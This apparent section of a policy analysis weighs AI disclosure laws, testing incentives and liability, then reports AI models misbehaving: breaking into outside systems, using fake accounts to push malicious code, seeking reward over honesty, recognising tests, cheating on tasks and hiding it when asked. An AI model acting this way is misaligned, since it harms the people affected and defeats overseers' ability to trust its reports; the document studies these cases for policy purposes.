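
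Some companies that buy AI systems care about people outside the deal, or fear bad publicity. A public hospital or government department can write citizens' interests into its purchasing rules. But these buyers would have to accept a worse deal, and competitors that refused to would have lower costs.

### What regulators, courts and voters can do

Courts can make a buyer or developer pay for harm to others. In the example above, the company prefers A by $10,000, so it would switch to B if it expected to pay more than a fifth of the $50,000 in harm. Disclosure can help victims prove what a company knew. But a rejected job applicant who never learns that an AI system misread her CV is unlikely to sue, and victims of rare failures may struggle to show which company was responsible.

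Regulators with the legal power to do so can restrict a dangerous system regardless of what its customers want. The federal health department justified ending the hospital rule partly by saying that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic replies that many of the tools built into health-record software fall outside FDA device review. In the Medicare pilot, by contrast, officials could see the vendors' performance and demand changes without having to persuade a customer to choose another product.

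Voters include people whose interests buyers do not consider, and SB 53 gathers evidence partly to inform their representatives. But elections cover many issues, and voters cannot react to confidential reports. Public consultations let people object more specifically, although the health department ended the model-card requirement when most commenters opposed doing so.

In the United States, the Constitution may also limit how much companies can be required to say about harm to others. Perault describes *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that companies assess risks to children online. The court, which is also considering AB 2013, called the required assessments "highly subjective" and held that the First Amendment applies even to reports that only the government sees. Keeping reports confidential may therefore protect a disclosure law from constitutional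 challenges less than its supporters hope.

Perault concludes that courts would probably strike down many requirements that companies predict an AI system's safety risks or bias. This is an advocate's reading, and much would depend on the wording of the law. But a law meant to reveal harm to outsiders would probably have a better chance in court if it required companies to report past incidents and specified test results rather than speculate about what might go wrong.

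## How a duty to disclose affects what developers test for

A company that must publish its test results has less reason to run tests. Without that duty, it would publish good results and could withhold bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that this effect can make mandatory disclosure worse than voluntary disclosure.

### The value of a test

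In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each firm sells a different product and at first doesn't know how much harm it will cause buyers. The firm can pay for a test that reveals the expected harm and can prove the result. Tests cost some firms more than others. Buyers bear the harm themselves, and they can't tell whether a silent firm has run the test.

Under a mandate, buyers assume that a silent firm has not tested, and they expect its product to cause average harm. A firm then pays for a test only if the cost *k* meets this condition:

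*k* ≤ E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

Here *h* is the harm, π(*h*) is the firm's profit when buyers expect that harm, and E means the average. The first term is the average profit of a firm that tests and publishes, and the second is the profit of a firm that doesn't test. Testing raises average profit because the firm can adjust its price to the result.

When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets a bad result can stay silent and look like one that never tested, as in Dye's model. This makes testing less risky. It also makes buyers suspicious of silence, which lowers the profit of firms that have no result to show. Firms therefore have more to gain from testing than they do when disclosure is mandatory.

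### A worked example

Suppose buyers value an AI system at anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The system costs nothing to produce, and it causes each buyer harm of either 0 or 60, with equal probability. People buy if the system is worth at least its price plus the harm they expect, *h*. The firm maximizes its profit by charging (100 − *h*)/2, which earns it (100 − *h*)²/400 per potential buyer.

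| Harm buyers expect | Price | Share who buy | Profit per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 30 | 35 | 35% | 12.25 |
| 40 | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| 60 | 20 | 20% | 4 |

Under a mandate, an untested firm earns 12.25. A firm that tests is equally likely to earn 25 or 4, an average of 14.5, so testing raises its expected earnings by 2.25. If test costs per potential buyer are spread evenly from 0 to 16, only the 14 percent of firms with costs below 2.25 test.

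Under voluntary disclosure, half the firms test. Half of those get a bad result and stay silent, so a third of silent firms are hiding harm of 60 and the rest are untested. Buyers therefore expect harm of 40 from a silent firm, and the firm earns 9. A test has a 50 percent chance of raising its earnings to 25 and otherwise changes nothing, so the test is worth 8. Half the firms have test costs below 8, which matches the starting assumption that half of them test.

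| | Mandate | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Most a firm will pay for a test | 2.25 | 8 |
| Firms that test | 14% | 50% |
| Firms that publish a result | 14% | 25% |
| Benefit to society before test costs | 18.85 | 19.50 |
| Spending on tests | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| Net benefit | 18.69 | 17.50 |

Mandatory disclosure leads firms to run fewer tests and publish fewer results than voluntary disclosure does. Its net benefit is still higher, because firms spend much less on testing. When disclosure is voluntary, many firms pay for a test mainly to escape buyers' suspicion, and much of what they gain comes at the expense of other firms.

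Cheaper tests can reverse this ranking. If costs run only from 0 to 3, every firm tests under voluntary disclosure, so silence reveals a bad result and unraveling is complete. Under the mandate, a quarter of firms don't test, because their costs exceed 2.25. Voluntary disclosure has a slightly higher net benefit, 20.25 compared with 20.06. The two rules tie when the most expensive test costs 4.5, and above that the mandate is better.

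Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which a mandate stops testing altogether. They could not find a simple general condition for when mandatory or voluntary disclosure is better. Their result is a warning that a mandate can discourage testing, but it doesn't show that AI disclosure laws do.

The model also leaves out an important reason to test, which is to find and fix problems. Suppose a firm in the example could remove the harm for 5 per potential buyer and prove that it had done so. A firm with a bad result would then fix the problem and earn 20, more than it could earn by staying silent. The firm would have nothing to hide, so a test would be worth 10.25 under either rule, and 64 percent of firms would test. A mandate is therefore most likely to discourage tests for problems that a developer doesn't know how to fix, or can fix only by making its AI model less useful.

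### Sellers who already suspect a problem

An earlier model, in Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), supports mandates on sellers more strongly. Shavell found that people have too much incentive to acquire information when disclosure is voluntary, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Buyers may need to be free to keep silent. For example, a mining company that had to tell a farmer about the ore under his land before buying it would have little reason to look for ore.

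The two models differ mainly in how much of the benefit a seller can keep. Shavell's seller can charge the full expected value of the asset, so it gains all the value that useful information adds. A firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model charges all its customers the same price, which leaves some of the benefit with them. If the firm in the example above could charge each customer the most they would pay, it would gain 4.5 from a test under a mandate, twice as much as before. AI developers probably fall in between, since they can negotiate with large customers but sell to most others at a list price.

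Shavell's result also depends on buyers and sellers knowing equally little before the test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, found that when sellers know more from the start, a mandate no longer produces the ideal outcome and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. In a 2017 version of the paper, they use the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house. Under a mandate, owners who expect good news pay for unnecessary surveys to set themselves apart, while owners who expect bad news avoid surveys so that buyers will take their houses for average ones. Yet if a buyer could repair the foundations, a survey would be most useful for the houses whose owners avoid it.

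An AI developer may be in a similar position, because its engineers often see a model behave strangely before anyone designs a formal test for the behavior. If the law requires companies to publish test results but not suspicions, a company that suspects a serious problem may have less incentive to investigate than one that doesn't.

Mandatory disclosure is still the better rule in the simplest version of Bar-Gill and Porat's model. Voluntary disclosure can be better when, for example, investigation costs differ between sellers or an owner can make repairs before selling.

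Bar-Gill and Porat also propose a compromise, letting sellers stay silent until the buyer signs the contract and then requiring them to disclose what they know. Sellers would investigate more than under an ordinary mandate, and the buyer would still learn about a problem in time to repair it. This could help a hospital that has bought an AI tool and can add human checks once it knows the tool's weaknesses. But the compromise works only if the buyer can't cancel the contract because of what the seller discloses. A customer with a monthly AI subscription could cancel, so the developer would have almost as much reason to avoid testing as under an ordinary mandate.

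### Duties to report and duties to test

The most direct remedy is to require firms to test their products and disclose the results, as Wisconsin's inspection rule does for used-car dealers. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate what firms investigate. But regulators rarely know what each test would cost or reveal, and their requirements tend to be narrow. American bicycle makers, for instance, must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

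Requiring every possible test would also be wasteful. If every firm in the worked example had to test, the net benefit would fall to 13.75 when costs run from 0 to 16, well below the result under either disclosure rule. When costs run only from 0 to 3, the net benefit would be 20.25, as good as under voluntary disclosure. A duty to test therefore makes most sense for cheap tests of serious risks.

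AI laws differ in how far they require companies to find things out:

| Law | Duty to test | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Yes, though companies choose many of the tests | Serious incidents; also evaluation results for signatories of the Code of Practice |
| EU AI Act, other general-purpose models (Article 53) | No specific tests | How the provider tested the model, and the results |
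| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In effect, because the technical file must include accuracy figures and test reports | Accuracy and known risks |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Mostly whatever the company's own framework promises | Summaries of risk assessments; critical safety incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar, plus an annual audit of compliance | Similar |
| California's AB 2013 | No | Training data |
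| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, an annual bias audit | A summary of the audit |

SB 53 gives companies some reason not to test thoroughly for catastrophic risks or monitor closely for incidents. A company that doesn't assess catastrophic risk from internal use has no assessment to summarize for the state. The time limit for reporting an incident begins only when the developer discovers it, so a company with weak monitoring will have fewer incidents to report. The main safeguard is the company's own framework, but the company can leave out any test it wants to avoid. New York's RAISE Act may leave less room for this because, according to the research group METR, it requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does.

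Even a company that has to test may choose a test that reveals little. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) modeled sellers who choose their own tests. They found that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that raising the standard for a pass could give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests. AI developers often set this standard themselves. A commentary in Fortune (2026) contrasts them with drug companies, which do not have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough.

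### Whether companies avoid tests in practice

The closest evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which covers bias audits of hiring tools. American regulators generally treat it as a sign of possible discrimination when a tool selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. The city law doesn't require a tool to meet this standard, but an employer that publishes a figure below it could be giving evidence to a federal agency or to a rejected applicant's lawyer.

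An employer may therefore find it cheaper to break the law. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum city fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a federal or private lawsuit could cost much more. It calls this a strong incentive toward "deliberate ignorance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

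There is better evidence that employers hide bad results than that they avoid finding them. Several auditors said that clients had paid for a required audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed two groups below the four-fifths mark, though it may have stopped using the tool. In the published reports, only nine of 386 ratios were below four-fifths, while auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. These findings could both be true, because each report contained about 30 ratios on average and one low ratio is enough for a tool to break the rule.

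Published audits can also be too narrow to reveal much. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) examined 116 audits and found problems such as missing demographic data and questionable use of "test data" in place of records from real applicants. Missing demographic data can hide a serious difference in selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women whose sex the employer hadn't recorded, the true ratio is 0.70. The paper shows that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule once the missing data are taken into account. But employers may lack demographic data for innocent reasons, and the city's rules allow some of the other omissions.

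Local Law 144 requires companies to test, so its poor enforcement record also shows the limits of mandatory testing. Stricter enforcement might help. After state auditors criticized the city in December 2025, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) encouraged companies to list all their hiring tools and obtain any missing audits. This is a law firm's advice to clients, and it doesn't show how many followed it.

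There seems to be no comparable study of whether frontier developers run fewer tests because of SB 53 or the EU AI Act. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that leading companies rarely evaluate a model both with and without its safeguards, and often report results too vaguely to inform policy. A company worried about publicity might well skip testing without safeguards, which would probably produce the more alarming result. But it might also skip that test to save time before a release.

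Other evidence suggests that disclosure laws have not stopped developers from testing. Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Fable 5.1 after SB 53 took effect. The Hugging Face break-in happened during one of OpenAI's hacking tests, and OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily. Neither case is conclusive, because a long system card doesn't show which tests the company decided against, and OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Developers also need many of these tests to improve their products, whether or not the law requires them to publish the results.

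Keeping results confidential could reduce the incentive to avoid tests, because a bad result that only a regulator sees does not directly reduce sales. It could also keep useful information from competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models AI laboratories whose warnings about a dangerous capability also give rivals a clue about the progress of the laboratory issuing the warning. In the model, more advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often, and adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce the chance that a public warning leads a rival to speed up.

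In August 2026, however, the Cato Institute (2026) criticized a voluntary White House testing program for AI models because the government would not publish the results, and asked how the public would then know that a model had no major misalignment problem. A regulator could publish a short verdict and keep the details confidential, but the verdict would affect sales, which would restore some of developers' incentive to avoid the test.

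### Making the seller pay for harm

Under strict liability, a company must compensate the people its product harms even if it was careful. Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, because buyers who know they will receive compensation don't need to know the risk, and the company gains nothing by hiding it.

In the worked example, a firm that must pay for the harm under strict liability would charge 50 if it knew the harm was 0, 80 if it knew the harm was 60, and 65 if it hadn't tested. Each price equals the total that buyers would face under a mandate, when expected harm is added to the price, so the same people buy and firms earn the same profits. A test is worth 2.25 whether or not the firm has to publish the result, and 14 percent of firms test. Strict liability thus achieves the same result as the mandate without anyone reading a disclosure,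 although it doesn't increase testing.

This equivalence no longer holds if buyers can protect themselves, for example by checking a model's answers. Full compensation would give them little reason to take care. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that courts could refuse compensation to careless buyers. Sellers would then want to reveal even unfavorable information, because buyers who knew about a risk would take suitable precautions.

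Bar-Gill and Porat reach a more favorable result for strict liability in their model. If buyers can cancel a sale whenever they discover a defect, sellers have no reason to hide defects, and they investigate exactly as much as they should. But sellers are also liable for defects that no investigation could have found. This could be a heavy burden for an AI developer, whose model may fail in ways that nobody knows how to test for.

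Holding sellers liable only for problems they should have known about would reduce that burden. But a court would have to work out what the seller suspected and whether a test was worth its cost, and Bar-Gill and Porat doubt that courts would have the information to do so. Such a rule might also discourage engineers from writing down their suspicions.

Penalties for concealment alone can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modeled a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. As the damages or the chance of getting caught rise, the seller discloses less often. A likely reason is that buyers will pay a silent seller more if they expect compensation for anything the seller has hidden. A fine paid to the state, as under SB 53, would not reassure buyers in this way.

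Strict liability works only if victims can notice the harm, trace it to the right company and collect compensation. The unlimited indemnities that some AI providers offer work like strict liability by contract, but they protect the customer rather than everyone the system might harm.

Polinsky and Shavell's model includes only harm to buyers. If all the harm in the example fell on other people and the firm did not have to pay for it, buyers would ignore the risk and the firm would earn 25 whatever a test revealed. It would have no commercial reason to pay for a test, with or without a disclosure duty. Making the firm compensate the people harmed would restore the value of a test to 2.25. If the firm did not have to compensate them, the law would have to require the test.

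## What a disclosure can say about a model's goals

A law can make sellers tell buyers a fact only if the sellers know it or can find it out. Nobody has yet observed a model's goals, including the company that trained it, so a company reporting truthfully on them might only be able to say that it does not know. Buyer and seller are equally ignorant, as with Wisconsin's newer used cars, whereas in a lemons problem the seller knows more than the buyer.

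Developers know how they trained the model, which tests they ran, what went wrong and how confident their own staff are. A law can make them disclose all of this, but it is only evidence about the model's goals, and readers can easily mistake it for proof of what those goals are.

### Asking for facts that nobody has

Guha and colleagues argue that a disclosure rule may demand information nobody can collect. Their example is American federal guidelines that ask developers to "outline potential impacts or risks" of a project. They doubt developers can tell in advance which impacts are likely or how serious they will be. Developers may also be unable to comply with rules that require them to explain how a model produces its outputs, because there is little consensus on how to measure whether a model is interpretable.

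A company required to state its model's goals would probably describe the goals it intended. That description could be accurate about the company's intentions and still mislead readers if the model were misaligned. The company could instead give its best guess at the model's actual goals, but a regulator could not prove the guess wrong. The rule would therefore favor companies willing to sound confident, and buyers would have no good reason to believe any of them.

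Guha and colleagues point out that American securities law gives companies some protection when their forecasts turn out to be wrong. Similar protection for honest estimates of misalignment would make developers more willing to publish them, but it would not make the estimates more accurate.

### What developers publish instead

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) puts the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

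The company's argument had become more elaborate by August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims, as one of its main points, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term roughly means a serious mismatch that affects the model's behavior in general and that the company has missed. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment.

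Each reason alone leads Anthropic to call such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they would fail in different circumstances. For example, if earlier models had also hidden their goals, Anthropic's experience with them would be reassuring for the wrong reason.

Reports of this kind draw on several types of evidence:

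| What the developer publishes | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behavior | What the developer was aiming for | Whether training achieved it |
| Training methods | Which goals the training could have encouraged | Which goals it did encourage |
| Behavior tests | How the model acts in situations like the tests | How it acts when it does not expect a test |
| Written reasoning and internal workings | Some of what influenced an action | Influences that researchers did not find |
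| Incidents | What the model did on at least one occasion | Why it did so, and how often it would do it again |
| Stated uncertainty | How far the developer trusts its own evidence | What the model's goals are |

Training methods are a clear case of information asymmetry, because outsiders can learn almost nothing about them unless developers disclose them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz describes several troubling practices that Anthropic disclosed in August. One was exposing models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to grading pressure during training. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does. Readers who know about this practice can give less weight to tests that rely on the model's written reasoning.

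Researchers also look for evidence inside a model, in the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI reviews cases in which this method revealed reasoning the model had not written down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use such cases to show that a model may be thinking about how someone will grade it without saying so. A suspicious pattern is informative, but researchers may fail to find one only because the method missed it.

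### What an incident shows

Readers can learn more from incidents than from planned tests because incidents show how a model acts when it can affect real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

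People can agree about what a model did and still disagree about what that shows about its goals. During other tests, Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems after a configuration error connected the models to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that the company had told Congress these break-ins were best understood as a consequence of the error, rather than "evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security but also names two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

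Anthropic's later explanation fits the evidence better, because an open internet connection does not explain why a model would break into someone's system. But the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, and a model that believed this might behave better if it knew its victims were real. A disclosure law could require the developer to publish the model's instructions and the record of what happened, so that outsiders could weigh both explanations. If the law required only the developer's conclusion, Congress would have received the first explanation.

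### Why a passed test may show little

Most of the evidence in these reports comes from tests that the model passed. How much a pass reveals about the model's goals depends on how often a misaligned model would also pass, and a report may not include that rate.

In a simple example, a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned before the test, and aligned models always pass. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a model which has passed is misaligned:

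P(misaligned | pass) = 0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9)

Here *m* is the chance that a misaligned model passes. If *m* is 20 percent, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If misaligned models recognize the test and pass it 90 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 9 percent. The developer would report "passed" in both cases. A reader who thought the two cases equally likely would put the chance of misalignment at about 6 percent.

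Running more tests may not help. If a misaligned model had a separate 90 percent chance of passing each test, ten passes would bring the chance of misalignment down to about 4 percent. But a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize others like it. Suppose that seven in eight misaligned models recognize every test and always pass, while the rest have a 20 percent chance of passing each one. A single test still has a 90 percent pass rate, but ten passes now tell the reader almost nothing more than one:

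| How misaligned models pass | Chance of misalignment after one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time on each test | 2.2% | Almost zero |
| 90% of the time, separately on each test | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| 90% of the time, because most recognize every test | 9.1% | 8.9% |

A failed test is also less conclusive in practice than in this example, where only misaligned models fail. If 5 percent of aligned models failed through ordinary mistakes and 10 percent of misaligned models failed, a failure would raise the chance of misalignment only from 10 to 18 percent.

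Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. Researchers repeatedly found signs of it in 2025 and 2026. The easiest sign to count is a model writing in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test. In July 2026, Anthropic reported such signs in some of its test runs. It chose its main case studies from runs without them, but warned that this was "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Counting written remarks therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how often models notice tests, and a model that stops making such remarks may still notice them.

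Evaluation awareness also makes progress harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement could come from better training or from a better ability to recognize tests. In its August report, Anthropic lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A developer can supply some evidence about *m*. It can deliberately train a model to misbehave and check whether the tests catch it, though a naturally misaligned model might be harder to catch. It can also study whether its models are able to hide anything. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview assessed how well the model could keep secrets and how much of its reasoning was opaque. Passing the tests is stronger evidence if the model is bad at concealment, but this reassurance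 is likely to weaken as models become more capable.

### Measuring one possible goal

Researchers have made progress with one kind of misalignment, reward-seeking. Developers train models partly with a grader, an automated process that scores outputs. A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes the grader rewards, even when its developer or user wants something else. The coding assistant described earlier, which aimed to pass tests rather than write working programs, would be a simple example. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

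To get around this, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A model that cares about what its developer wants should follow the leadership's preference in both cases, while one that seeks reward should follow the grader's.

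They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version appeared honest when it believed that honesty was to its advantage. A customer who saw it only under those conditions would have had little reason to suspect a problem. In separate coding tests, the later versions also matched the grader's preferences more often on trivial matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

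Højmark and colleagues trained the false beliefs into the model because a capable model might treat a preference stated in the instructions as a test. They saw models do this. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so the results do not describe a product that anyone can buy. The results also do not establish the model's deeper goal. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek approval so that its developers will not modify it, and this test cannot distinguish between the two. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may seek reward on some kinds of task and not on others.

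For disclosure, the method matters as much as the result, because the test requires retraining the model, which a developer could do but a customer who can only send the model questions could not. A developer could now pay to answer one narrow question about a model's goals that nobody could answer before. A disclosure rule could therefore require developers to test for at least this form of misalignment and report what they find.

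### What METR concluded from Anthropic's report

Anthropic let the research group METR read the internal version of its August report. In the resulting review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

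The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A buyer who saw only the conclusion of "low" might assume that Anthropic had shown its models to have good goals. The reviewers' view was closer to thinking that the models could not yet cause a catastrophe even if their goals were bad, and that might not hold for a more capable model.

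Anthropic also withheld some examples from the public version that led the reviewers to think its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a real case of information asymmetry, unlike the models' goals.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written in the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

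### Comparing models by how often they cheat

Reports like Anthropic's do not help a buyer choose between two companies' models, because each company picks its own tests and wording. Outside testers can run the same tests on every company's models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its results that includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

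Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

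| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This test comes closer to a useful label than anything a developer writes about its own model. The test is the same for every company, the results differ widely, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. A company choosing an agent to work unsupervised has good reason to care whether the agent cheats in one run out of a hundred or in more than half.

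The rates describe behavior, though, and several goals could produce the same rate. A model might cheat rarely because it tries to do what people want, or because it recognizes the scenarios and knows that testers penalize cheating. The average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. A rate of 0.8 percent could come from a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24.

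It is also uncertain how much small-scale cheating reveals about more serious behavior. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. Højmark and colleagues cite studies that give this view some support, since training models to cheat openly also made them misbehave in unrelated situations. The studies give weaker support to the inference that a model that rarely cheats on small tasks is safe with large ones.

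Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 1,518 records of 22 models attempting a well-known set of hacking challenges. Under normal instructions, 37 percent of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. On average, models passed 41.5 percent of attempts but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. The strictest warning against cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it, and in four models a warning increased it. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic had published near-perfect pass rates on these challenges for Claude Opus 4.6 without auditing them for cheating. A buyer could not have told from such a score whether the model had cheated.

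Asking a model what it did is no substitute for checking the records. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

### False reassurance

Some critics think developers' reports on misalignment calm readers more than they inform them, and the wording can contribute to this. One section of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, is headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". The company could only infer this from tests, training and experience with earlier models, but the heading reads like a finding about the model's goals.

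Anthropic also lacked some of the evidence at the time. An early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to an outside system in January, but the company did not discover this until August, so a reader in February could not have known that evidence was missing. The incident does not prove the heading wrong, since a model can do harm without pursuing a coherent hidden goal.

Public versions can also sound more certain than private ones. Anthropic's August report covers how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a separate question from misalignment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the increase at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version allowed that it might plausibly be higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of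 the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the public still cannot check the conclusion.

### How disclosure helps outsiders correct errors

Several mistakes in the same record were discovered because a company had to show its work to someone else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the January break-in. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 test records and reported three incidents. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

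An outside reader can also catch errors of reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, which relied partly on a survey of the company's staff. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and judged the survey too small and crude to show much. It still agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had since appeared. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

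METR could not have made either criticism if Anthropic had published only a rating. The complaint about false reassurance is therefore strongest against reports that give a verdict without the evidence, and weaker against those that describe methods, anomalies and doubts in enough detail for others to challenge them. Mowshowitz takes a similar view of the August report. He finds the new information in it alarming, but notes that Anthropic did not have to reveal it.

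This favors detailed disclosure, but only where a reader is equipped to evaluate it. METR has technical staff and had access to private material, both of which ordinary customers lack. Most of these examples also involve one company that chose to publish unusually long reports and invite outside reviewers. They show what disclosure can achieve with a fairly cooperative developer, but are weaker evidence about developers that would do only what the law required.

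### What a rule could usefully require now

A legislator who wanted to act today should not ask companies to certify their models' goals. The EU's Code of Practice avoids this mistake, but it asks for only a high-level description of a model's tendencies. A more useful rule could require facts that developers already have or can obtain:

- every result from a named set of behavior tests, with the share of runs in which the model showed signs of recognizing the test
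- how often the same tests catch models that the company has deliberately trained to misbehave
- what the training rewarded, including any known errors, such as grading the model's written reasoning
- incidents and near misses, with an account of which records the company searched and how
- what the company has not been able to establish, and what evidence would change its assessment
- a statement from any outside reviewer about what the company withheld and whether it affected the reviewer's conclusions

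The second item would give readers a rough value for *m* in the example above, which "passed" alone does not. The law would have to require companies to run the first two tests, since a duty to publish results can discourage testing. Readers need the account of the search because "three incidents" means something different after a search of 141,000 records than after one of 481 million.

Some information should go only to certain readers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments receive details of how a company trains its models, including what the training rewards. Information about risks, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. This would protect most trade secrets while letting several expert readers examine a company's claims.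 Customers would still need a public version, and the cheating rates suggest that comparable figures from an outside tester would serve them better than a developer's account of its own model.

Most transparency rules require a report when a company releases a model, but the company may use the model internally for months before then, and incidents can surface long afterwards. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising for misalignment than separate reports on each new model. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk already follow a similar schedule, although the public cannot see them.

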